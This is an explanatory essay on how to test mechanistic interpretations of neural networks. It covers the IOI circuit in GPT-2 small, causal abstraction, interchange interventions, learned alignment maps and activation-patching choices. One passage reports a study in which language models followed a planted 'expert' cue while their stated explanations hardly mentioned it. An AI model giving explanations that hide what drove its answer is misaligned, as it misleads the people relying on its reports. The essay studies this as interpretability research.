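# How to test whether a mechanistic interpretation of a neural network is valid, and whether such testing can scale

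## What a mechanistic interpretation claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. A mechanistic interpretation is a claim about which parts of a network produce a particular behaviour and what those parts compute. The claim may be false, incomplete, or true only for the sentences on which researchers tested it. Most of this research is on transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and almost every other large language model, so understanding how to test these claims requires a rough idea of how a transformer works.

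### How a transformer makes a prediction

A language model predicts the next piece of a text. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. From then on the model keeps one running vector for each token position. Researchers call it the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared channel that every part of the model reads from and writes to. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back:

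stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The final stream is therefore the original token vector plus the sum of everything the components added, so it makes sense to ask how much one component contributed. The contributions are not fully separate, though, because a normalisation step rescales the stream and whatever an early component adds also changes what later ones compute.

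Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query at each position, and a key and a value at each position it can look back to, all as learned linear functions of the stream. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of that position's value that the head adds to the stream at the query's position. Researchers say that a head "attends" to a word when the word gets a large share. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. An MLP layer maps the stream into a wider space with a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number there, and maps the result back down with another matrix. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final position into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

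A component's activations are the numbers it outputs as the network computes a prediction. Anyone who has the weights can record every activation, or overwrite any of them during a run and see how this affects the prediction.

### Features, dictionaries and circuits

A single neuron, which is one number in an activation vector, is a poor unit of explanation because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation for this is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model stores more properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis, but it has shaped how the field uses the word "feature", which means a direction or unit in activation space that someone claims represents one property of the input or output, such as "this name has occurred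 before".

The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of the large one. They record the activation vector *h* at one place in the model over a great deal of text. An encoder turns each *h* into a much longer list *z* in which nearly every entry is zero. A decoder then rebuilds *h* as a weighted sum of directions from a learned dictionary, with the entries of *z* as the weights. Training minimises

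‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the total size of the entries in *z* (which pushes most of them to zero), and λ sets the exchange rate between the two. What comes out is a dictionary of thousands or even millions of directions without names. The names come later, when a person or another language model looks at the passages on which a feature is most active and guesses what they have in common. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, accordingly class SAEs as correlational. The training objective above rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and it contains no term for whether the large model uses a given direction for anything.

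A circuit is a claim on a larger scale. If we draw the model as a graph, with components or features as nodes and the flow of information as edges, a circuit is the part of the graph that supposedly carries out a behaviour. Researchers have to choose the nodes, and the choice matters. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that attention heads, like neurons, can do several unrelated jobs, so the architecture's components may not match the way the computation is divided.

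### The running example: indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes what is probably the most debated circuit. The paper studies GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model is tiny by present standards, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that is not the subject of the last clause, in this case "Mary".

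GPT-2 small does this well, though how well depends on the measure. Over 100,000 generated sentences, Wang and colleagues found that the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Their main measure was the logit difference, the right name's raw score minus the wrong name's, which averaged 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), one of many later works to reuse the task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The two percentages need not conflict, because the model can score "Mary" above "John" while scoring some third word above both, and the prompts may differ too. But anyone interpreting "how GPT-2 does IOI" has to specify which of these behaviours they are explaining.

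A person could solve the task in three steps: find the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output what is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 heads do this. (The number is 28 in the conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild*.) They say the main groups of heads work as follows.

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend back to the first "John" and write into the stream that the name has occurred before, and where. Induction heads deliver the same signal by a detour, with the help of previous token heads, which have left a trace of "John" on the word after it.
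- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the final word, "to". They fetch the signal from the second "John" and use it to steer the next group away from both occurrences of that name. The signal carries the name itself and also its position, and the position has the greater effect.
- Name mover heads also act at "to". They attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

Two other groups of heads complicate this account. Negative name mover heads lower the right answer's score, and Wang and colleagues speculate that this reduces the model's loss when it is wrong. Backup name mover heads do little to raise the score until the regular name movers are disabled, and then they take over. When the researchers disabled all the name movers, expecting the behaviour to collapse, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

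The account also leaves out the MLP layers, which are half of the architecture. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on these layers in their main experiments. In early trials, they could remove any single MLP layer except the first and still see good performance, but removing all the MLP layers after the first destroyed the model's ability to do the task. Those layers contribute something the task needs, but the circuit does not include an explanation of what they do.

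### Five claims that are easy to confuse

The finding people call "the IOI circuit" combines several claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that a component matters. Mueller and colleagues define this exactly as the indirect effect, which is the change in a measure, such as the logit difference, when the model is run again on the same input with the component's activation forced to some other value. In a variant of this test that isolates a head's direct influence on the output, Wang and colleagues replaced the contributions of three late heads with what the same heads produce on sentences with three unrelated names, and the logit difference dropped sharply. This shows that the three heads matter to the answer, but not what they do. A small effect also doesn't show that a component does nothing. In the 5% result, the effect was small because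 other heads compensated for the name movers, even though the name movers had been producing the answer.

A second claim is that a set of components is sufficient, meaning that the behaviour survives when one ablates everything else (replaces its activations with a value that carries no relevant information). The IOI circuit passes this test fairly well, keeping 87% of the full model's logit difference. Even when a set is sufficient, other components may also be able to produce the behaviour. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that contains two separate circuits, either of which can produce the answer. A researcher who found only one of them would get a perfect score on this test but miss the other.

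The claim that no smaller set of heads suffices is much stronger. Proving it by brute force would require trying every subset, and 26 heads have about 67 million. Wang and colleagues tested the weaker claim that each head makes a difference when some particular set of other heads is removed. Their circuit is not minimal in the stronger sense, because a smaller version without the backup and negative heads reproduced the behaviour about as well. I don't count this against them, since they included the backup heads for completeness, but it means that the smallest set that works differs from the set of everything the model uses whenever a model has backup components.

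The fourth claim is about what a component computes. "This head copies whichever name it attends to" applies beyond the IOI sentences, so it needs evidence from beyond them. Wang and colleagues simulated what each name mover would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions in more than 95% of cases, against less than 20% for an average head, which gives the label "name mover" some support. The labels for the duplicate token and induction heads have less support, and the researchers list checks on these heads that they left out for lack of time. The induction label is particularly awkward because it comes from earlier work, where such heads continued a repeated sequence, whereas in the IOI circuit they supply a pointer to the first "John".

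The last kind of claim is that a feature has a particular meaning. Sharkey and colleagues divide such descriptions into what makes a component active and what happens downstream once it is. Suppose someone labels an SAE feature "repeated name". The label is too narrow if the feature is active on every repeated word, whether or not it is a name. Or the feature might track repeated names perfectly while nothing later in the model depends on it, in which case the label describes the text correctly but explains none of the model's behaviour.

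### Why there is no answer key

The weights of GPT-2 small are public, and anyone can use them to recompute every step of every prediction exactly. An interpretation of the model can still be in doubt because it describes the computation much more coarsely than individual multiplications, in terms such as "find the duplicate", and the weights alone don't show which coarse description is right.

No designer can confirm an interpretation of the IOI procedure in GPT-2, because nobody wrote that procedure into the model. According to Sharkey and colleagues, developers design only the training process, and the network learns the rest. Reverse-engineering commercial software is different because a programmer wrote the source code being recovered. Researchers can build small models around a known algorithm and test their methods on those, but the known algorithm lets them check interpretations of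 only the small models. Barez and colleagues leave open whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth at all, or whether several descriptions at different levels could be equally valid.

The fact that an explanation makes sense is weak evidence that it is correct, though it is tempting to rely on when there is no answer key. The evidence is especially weak for IOI. Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because it has a simple algorithm that people can understand, so the three-step explanation would have sounded right whatever the model was doing. Models do not always use the algorithm a person would expect. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). A person might do this with ordinary carrying, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood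 only in retrospect.

Explanations of features can also mislead. People can find a plausible theme in the passages that most activate an arbitrarily chosen direction. Sharkey and colleagues cite Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), whose annotators gave the same directions in the language model BERT very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. Language models can now produce explanations that are fluent but partly wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes a confident account of the IOI circuit by GPT-5, which names several of the right groups of heads but credits the discovery to the wrong organisation and gets a mechanism wrong. In GPT-5's account, the S-inhibition heads directly lower the score of the subject's name, whereas Wang and colleagues found that they turn the name movers' attention away from it. Sharkey and colleagues treat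 any description of a component as a hypothesis until it has passed a test, and they criticise the field for often skipping that step.

### What a validator asks

Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluating interpretations: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Below are the questions a validator wants answered, which cover these dimensions in plainer terms and add rival explanations.

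A mechanistic interpretation is a claim about the computation a network performs, so interventions must show that the parts it names have the effects it assigns to them. Matching the network's outputs is not enough, since two systems can give the same answers through different computations.

A mechanistic interpretation can be incomplete. The account of the IOI circuit, for example, leaves out the MLP layers. Omissions can also easily go unnoticed. Researchers found the backup heads only after disabling the heads they already knew about.

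Wang and colleagues tested their interpretation on new inputs by inserting a remark such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. If the model finds the answer by detecting duplicates, this should cause more errors, and it did. The model scored the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary IOI sentences. When the inserted remark repeated the subject's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. This was a success for the general idea, but the detailed account did less well, because the S-inhibition heads now also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis had not covered.

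The evidence for an interpretation might also fit a rival account. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers published three successive explanations of small networks trained on group operations, a family of tasks from abstract algebra. Each explanation corrected the one before it.

One measure of an account's usefulness, suggested by Barez and colleagues, is how much better people predict a model's behaviour on unseen inputs with the explanation than without it. Sharkey and colleagues propose a stricter test, a fair comparison with other ways of reaching the same practical goal. The confusing sentences about Mary's good day would probably not meet this standard, because Wang and colleagues concede that, with enough effort, someone could have found them without knowing the circuit.

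## Stating the interpretation as a testable causal claim

The three-step account of IOI, stated only in English, is compatible with almost anything the attention heads turn out to do. To make it testable, researchers have to turn it into predictions about what happens when they intervene on the network. The most developed way to do this is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) propose in *Causal Abstraction* as a foundation for the whole field. On this theory, an algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network if changing a step of the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching part of the network.

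### Swapping one variable

The researcher first writes the algorithm as a small causal model, which lists the variables, the values each can take, and a rule for computing each variable from the ones before it. An alignment then assigns a group of the network's activations to each variable. The groups cannot overlap, and any activation outside them is not part of the claim. The alignment is needed because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable.

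The test is called an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a "base" input and a "source" input, copies the activations for one variable from the source run into the base run, and lets the network finish. The researcher then makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the two answers. The copied activations come from a real run, whereas some ablations insert zeros or averages.

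Suppose a network adds three numbers x, y and z, and someone claims that it first computes S = x + y in some part P and then adds z. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), S is 9. In the claimed algorithm, changing S to 9 and leaving z at 3 gives 12. So if the claim is true, copying P's activations from the source run into the base run will change the network's output from 6 to 12.

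If the answer stays at 6, the swap had no effect and the claim about P has failed. An answer of 15 is also a failure, because P must then be carrying z as well. An answer of 12 is a success, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that computed y + z first and kept that in P would also output 12, since 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. The two hypotheses predict the same answer because every number in this source is 3 larger than in the base. With the source (2, 4, 7), the numbers rise by 1, 2 and 4, so each rival hypothesis predicts a different answer.

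| What P holds | Answer with source (4, 5, 6) | Answer with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 8 |
| z | 9 | 10 |
| x + y (the claim) | 12 | 9 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |

Swapping P's activations between inputs can't show whether P holds x + y or holds x and y separately for a later layer to add. If x and y are stored separately, the swap carries over both, so the answer is the same in either case, whichever numbers the researcher chooses. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher needs a more detailed claim with its own prediction, for example that P's activations are identical for (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3).

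### Scoring many swaps

One swap proves little, so researchers make many and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share in which the network and the algorithm agree:

IIA = (1/N) × Σ 1[network's answer after swap *i* = algorithm's answer after swap *i*]

Here N is the number of swaps, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Geiger and colleagues define IIA as an average over a probability distribution of interventions, and the choice of distribution can make a claim look better supported than it is. If the base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy. Similarly, when the variable has the same value in both inputs, the claim predicts that the swap won't change the answer, so a part with no effect on the answer can still produce a match. In a true-or-false task where half the pairs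 are like this, such a part will score about 50%.

Occasionally it is possible to try every swap. Geiger and colleagues hand-built a small network for a task called hierarchical equality, in which the input is two pairs of shapes and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or both pairs differ. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for whether each pair matches. With three shapes there are only 81 inputs, which gives 6,561 combinations of base and source for swapping one variable and 531,441 for swapping both variables from different sources. The network agreed with the algorithm every time, as it should, since they had chosen the weights to implement it. For a language model the possible inputs are far too many for this, and researchers test a sample. (Causal scrubbing, a related method, makes many swaps at once to test a whole hypothesis.)

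### Learning where the variable is

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that Geiger and colleagues trained on hierarchical equality instead of building by hand. Inspecting its weights did not show whether it used the algorithm, and searching for groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables also failed. Trained networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons, but rotating the layer's coordinates was enough to reveal the variables.

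Distributed alignment search (DAS) is the method that finds such a rotation. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many dimensions, *k*, the variable should occupy. DAS then multiplies the activation vectors from the base and source runs by a rotation matrix R, replaces the first *k* coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector, and rotates the result back:

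h_new = Rᵀ × [first *k* coordinates of R·h_source, remaining coordinates of R·h_base]

The network finishes its run from h_new. Gradient descent adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to raise the probability of the answer that the algorithm gives after the same swap. With *k* = 1, the result is a single direction that supposedly holds the variable. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs that DAS didn't train on.

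DAS makes it practical to test claims about variables that no single neuron represents. But the researcher trains a map until the claim passes the test, instead of testing a location named beforehand. A success is therefore weaker evidence the more easily the same training could have made a false claim pass.

### With a flexible enough map, almost any algorithm fits

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be a rotation, which is a very limited kind of map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm can be aligned perfectly with any network, provided that five assumptions hold.

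- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- At every layer, and for every possible answer, some setting of the activations produces that answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to pair with the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the assumption about lost information almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. They acknowledge that the assumption about producing every answer can fail in theory, though it seems to hold for language models in practice.

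Roughly, the result holds because the activations still contain the whole input. A flexible enough map can recover the input from them, compute the variable, and produce new activations that lead to the required answer. The map then does the computation that the claim attributes to the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard trace this problem to Putnam and Searle, whose "triviality" arguments relied on loose mappings between physical states and computational states.

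The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train one. On hierarchical equality, a non-linear map (a reversible neural network) gave close to perfect IIA in every layer of a small trained network. Rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier layers, which could be mistaken for evidence about where the network keeps its variables. The most complex map also reached over 80% IIA on untrained networks with random weights.

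They repeated this for IOI on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded whether the names came in the order "A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to". The non-linear map aligned this algorithm with models of every size, including the two smallest, which never learn the task. With random weights, the IIA was 100%. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

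However, one algorithm for hierarchical equality, in which the network simply copies the first object, stayed near 50% under every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map being too small, since the object's identity does seem to be present in the activations. If they are right, a low score can also reflect the map more than the network.

### Restricting the map

The obvious response is to allow only rotations, which worked fairly well in the Pythia experiments. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn IOI around training step 3,000. The largest non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every step, even before training began. The rotation's score roughly followed the model's own accuracy, as a useful test's score should, and came close to perfect only when the model was fully trained. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the intuition favouring rotations,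 and the rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that it too was learning some of the task.

Restricting the map also assumes that networks store variables linearly, as directions. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks that use a vector's magnitude to store a symbol's position in a sequence. No rotation can isolate a variable stored this way. But in 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues, however, see strong evidence in the literature that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. If networks do this, a test that allows only rotations will reject some true claims.

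The test can also accept false interpretations. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when the map is linear. In two-digit addition, for example, the proposed variable could be whether to carry a one. 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't, so swapping the carry from the second sum into the first should turn 91 into 81. Suppose the model has a direction that separates sums with a carry from sums without one, but doesn't use it, and pushing the activations along a separate direction raises or lowers the answer by ten. A learned map can combine the two directions into one "variable". Swapping this variable changes the answer exactly as the algorithm predicts, even though the model itself never connects the two directions.

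*Parasite Features* found what looks like such a case in Llama 3.1 8B. Rotations alone couldn't align the carry, but adding a linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates gave a high IIA. Ablating those two dimensions changed the model's addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same as after ablating two random dimensions, so the supposed carry variable could control the answer without being needed for it. Other parts of a model can compensate for an ablation, as the backup heads in the IOI circuit did, so the paper treats this result as strong evidence rather than proof.

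The same method also worked for an implausible variable. In Pythia-1B, the researchers found a feature through which the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural (as if "the woman" took "are"), though neither English nor the model follows such a rule.

The case against pure rotations is weaker. *Parasite Features* proves that they can produce the same illusion, but only under stricter conditions, and in both main experiments they did clearly worse than the slightly more flexible map. Researchers had already disagreed about how to interpret such cases. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that a swap is misleading if it exploits directions the later layers don't use. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along such directions, so their involvement doesn't by itself discredit a result. The ablation helps here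 because it tests whether the model depends on the direction without a swap.

### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

The other reply to the theorem is that a map which computes the answers itself has memorised something and should fail on unseen inputs. Sutter and colleagues confirmed this for IOI, where the non-linear map's IIA was low when none of the names in the test sentences had appeared in the training sentences.

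An ordinary random split of the data is a weak test, though. The near-perfect scores on random networks came from test examples that the map hadn't trained on, but these used the same names as the training examples. The misleading features in Llama and Pythia-1B also passed on held-out examples. A better test withholds whatever the map could have memorised, such as all sentences with certain names or, in the adding network, all inputs with certain values of x + y.

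Sutter and colleagues think researchers must choose the map case by case. Until someone finds a principled rule, a high IIA is the strongest evidence for an interpretation when the map is simple, the test inputs differ in relevant ways from those used to fit it, and ablating the variable damages the behaviour.

### What to settle before the test

All of these choices can be made after seeing the results, and a researcher who makes them then can rescue almost any claim. For the adding network, a claim that is ready for testing might be:

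> When the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 99, one direction in layer 3 holds x + y. We will find the direction by learning a rotation on inputs that exclude a fifth of the possible values of x + y, then test it on 2,000 swaps that involve those values and change x + y. The claim fails if IIA is below 95%, if y + z scores as high at the same location, or if the network's sums stay correct when we ablate the direction.

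The claim should state its scope first because an interpretation may be right for only some inputs. Wang and colleagues' circuit behaved differently when a sentence repeated both names, so a claim about "IOI" can't be tested on such sentences unless it specifies whether they count. The scope should also include the number of swaps, since each swap requires a run of the network.

Whether two interpretations compete depends on how finely they describe the computation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Their example is checking whether a list is a rearrangement of the numbers 1 to 10. A model can sort the list and compare it with 1 to 10, or look for duplicates by counting, and each approach has variants. They wrote six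 algorithms, generated 100 transformers for each, and measured whether a model's activations were closer to those of other models with the same algorithm than to those of models with a different one. Their score is near 1 if the two groups are indistinguishable and near 0 if they are easy to tell apart. Models with the same algorithm scored high. The four sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms. "It sorts" and "it sorts in descending order" are therefore different claims, and a researcher should decide which one they are making.

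Sun and Toneva then applied the score to IOI, where earlier work had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This is encouraging, although two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva can only guess why. For IOI, the method also requires a previously identified circuit, because it creates variants of a model by altering the components outside that circuit.

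The threshold needs to be chosen carefully. In Geiger and colleagues' framework, the researcher chooses how to measure the distance between the network's result and the algorithm's, which interventions to include, how to summarise the distances, and what threshold to apply. An average of 95% could mean scattered errors, or total failure on 5% of inputs that share some feature. Taking the worst case instead of the average would reveal the difference. Geiger and colleagues say the choice depends on the intended use, and note that safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation for some inputs but not others.

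A threshold is also hard to interpret without knowing what a variable with no real role would have scored. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, makes this comparison the core of an evidence standard:

specificity = effect of intervening on the variable − effect of a matched control

The control should go through the same procedure as the proposed variable but carry no information about it. Eftekharizadeh gave language models multiple-choice questions along with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, yet the models' explanations of their answers hardly ever mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the computation behind the explanation still used the cue. In one model, a learned direction predicted the cue very accurately, and intervening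 on it had a clearly larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the expert had named.

Eftekharizadeh fixed the methods, controls and decision rules before looking at the test data, and analysed each test set once. He chose where to intervene in the model based on where the cue was represented, not on where an intervention worked. By his standard, a failed control means only that the claim is "not established", because the model might use the cue elsewhere or encode it differently. Only a more specific claim can be refuted. For example, failed swaps can refute the claim that "this direction in layer 3 holds x + y", but not the claim that "the network computes x + y somewhere".

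A fourth model passed Eftekharizadeh's criterion on one of the measures. But the interventions on the cue and its control turned out to differ in size, and changing the cue also changed whether it agreed with the model's answer. Either could explain the pass. Eftekharizadeh reported both alternative explanations with the result and did not change the criterion.

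## Choosing the intervention

Eftekharizadeh's one pass was hard to interpret partly because the interventions he compared differed in size. Every experiment of this kind requires choosing which activation to overwrite, what to replace it with, which run to do this in, and how to measure the effect. These choices determine what the experiment tests, and they can change a circuit's score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all of these choices the same way.

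### The replacement value

Zero ablation replaces an activation with zeros. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value. If a component outputs roughly 10 on every input, setting it to 0 is a large change that may damage the behaviour even though the component carries no information about the task. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation (also called activation patching) uses its value from a run on a different input. Miller and colleagues point out that these two methods remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs.

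The second prompt, which researchers call the corrupted prompt, therefore limits what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that register the language. For the IOI prompt "John and Mary … John", where the answer is "Mary", the options include:

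| Corrupted prompt | Answer | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "John and Mary … Mary" | John | The answer and its position |
| "Mary and John … Mary" | John | The answer, but not its position |
| "Mary and John … John" | Mary | The position, but not the answer |
| "Alice and Bob … Charlie" | None | All the names, and whether one repeats |

A head that carries only the position of the repeated name will show no effect with the second prompt, because that position stays the same. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small prompt changes for exploring a model. They recommend wider changes for confirming a circuit, so that the prompts vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

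Some early studies of factual recall corrupted the prompt by adding random noise to its token vectors. This method has fallen out of favour, partly because it is sensitive to the amount of noise. With slightly less noise than the original study used, the model can still recover the right answer, so the corruption fails.

### Components and connections

Overwriting a component's output changes the input to everything after it. Path patching tests a single connection by passing the replacement value to one later component and leaving the input to the others unchanged. This can distinguish between two structures. In the first, A affects C only through B. In the second, A affects C directly, and B also reads A and boosts or dampens the signal. Overwriting A's whole output changes C in both cases, but patching only the direct connection from A to C changes C only in the second.

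Researchers can also isolate whole chains of connections from input to output, but the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers, which Miller and colleagues say often makes the approach impractical. Each patch also requires a separate run of the model. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore suggest starting with the residual stream, then moving to components, and testing connections last.

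### Noising and denoising

An experimenter can copy activations in either direction between a run on a clean prompt, where the model shows the behaviour, and a run on a corrupted prompt, where it doesn't. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run, and if the behaviour breaks, the clean activation was necessary for it. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run, and if the behaviour returns, that activation was sufficient to restore it.

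The two can give opposite results for the same component. Suppose that A and B both feed C, which produces the output. In the AND case, C works only if both A and B carry the clean signal, while in the OR case it works if either does.

| Patch | AND case | OR case |
|---|---|---|
| Noise A | Behaviour breaks | No change |
| Noise A and B | Behaviour breaks | Behaviour breaks |
| Denoise A | No change | Behaviour returns |
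| Denoise A and B | Behaviour returns | Behaviour returns |

Denoising one component at a time would miss A in the AND case, and noising one at a time would miss it in the OR case. Both cases occur in real models. A later head that depends on an earlier one resembles an AND, and the name movers and their backups in the IOI circuit resemble an OR. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool for non-experts, comes with the rule that if a patch leaves the output unchanged, "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere". That is wrong in the AND case, where the output needs the information in A, but restoring A alone doesn't restore the behaviour.

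A denoising patch can also succeed without identifying every component of a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, even though the head is part of the circuit, because the neuron's clean value already reflects the word the head copied. Denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit, meaning a set of components that together carry the whole signal at some stage.

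The same issue arises when testing a whole circuit. Miller and colleagues note that if the experimenter copies the circuit's clean activations into a corrupted run, the clean signal can also travel along connections outside the circuit. Starting from a clean run and corrupting every connection outside the circuit prevents this, so it is the stricter test of whether the circuit is sufficient.

### The measure

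The logit difference suits transformers because each component adds its output to the residual stream, and so adds a roughly fixed amount to the gap between two logits. Its effect on a probability is less consistent. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, raising a logit by 2 can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on how probable the answer already was. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) sums the probabilities of an idiom's figurative continuations and treats a fall in the sum as evidence that the patched component is necessary, but the size of the fall depends partly on how probable those continuations were before patching.

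Accuracy is an even cruder measure, because it changes only when the model's top answer changes. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used DAS to look for the order of the two names in GPT-2 small. Swapping a learned direction in the attention output of layer 8 (counting from zero) gave the predicted answer about 48% of the time, compared with about 0% in any single head of that layer. They conclude that the information may be spread over several heads, so a head that scores zero may still contribute.

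In a denoising experiment, the logit difference can make a patch that only damages the model look like a partial recovery. The corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, and damaging the model reduces that answer's lead. Checking the two logits separately exposes the problem.

A third option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's full distribution over next tokens before the patch, P, with the one after it, Q:

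KL = Σ P(token) × log [P(token) / Q(token)]

KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. This helps with components such as the negative name movers, because a circuit without them can match or exceed the full model's logit difference while behaving differently. However, KL also reflects changes unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, which takes little extra compute once the model has run. When the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most.

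### Activations the model never produces

An intervention can put the network into a state that no input would produce, and its behaviour there may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Replacing activations with zeros or random noise carries the greatest risk of this. Means and resampled values stay closer to normal activations, which is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching to other kinds of ablation.

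Patching doesn't remove the problem, though. The inserted activation comes from a real run, but its combination with the other activations may be new. For example, a patched run can contain one component's response to "Louvre" alongside every other component's response to "Colosseum".

### Later layers can compensate

When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, other heads took over. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar self-repair in a much larger language model, a 7-billion-parameter member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They studied the model as it completed factual statements, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's output adds to the top answer's logit. They calculated it by passing that output straight through the model's final matrix. The ablation effect is how much the logit changes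 when a resampled activation replaces the layer's output.

For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In the examples that McGrath and colleagues traced, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more. Some MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less. DeepMind had trained the model without dropout (randomly disabling parts of a network during training), so dropout can't explain the redundancy.

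Self-repair is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 0.7 from *The Hydra Effect*, meaning that if a component had added 1 to the logit, removing it lowered the logit by only 0.3 because its backups restored the rest. They consider a drop of this size large enough to notice. But relying on a noticeable drop would be risky in general, since the backups in the IOI circuit hid almost all of the effect of removing the name movers.

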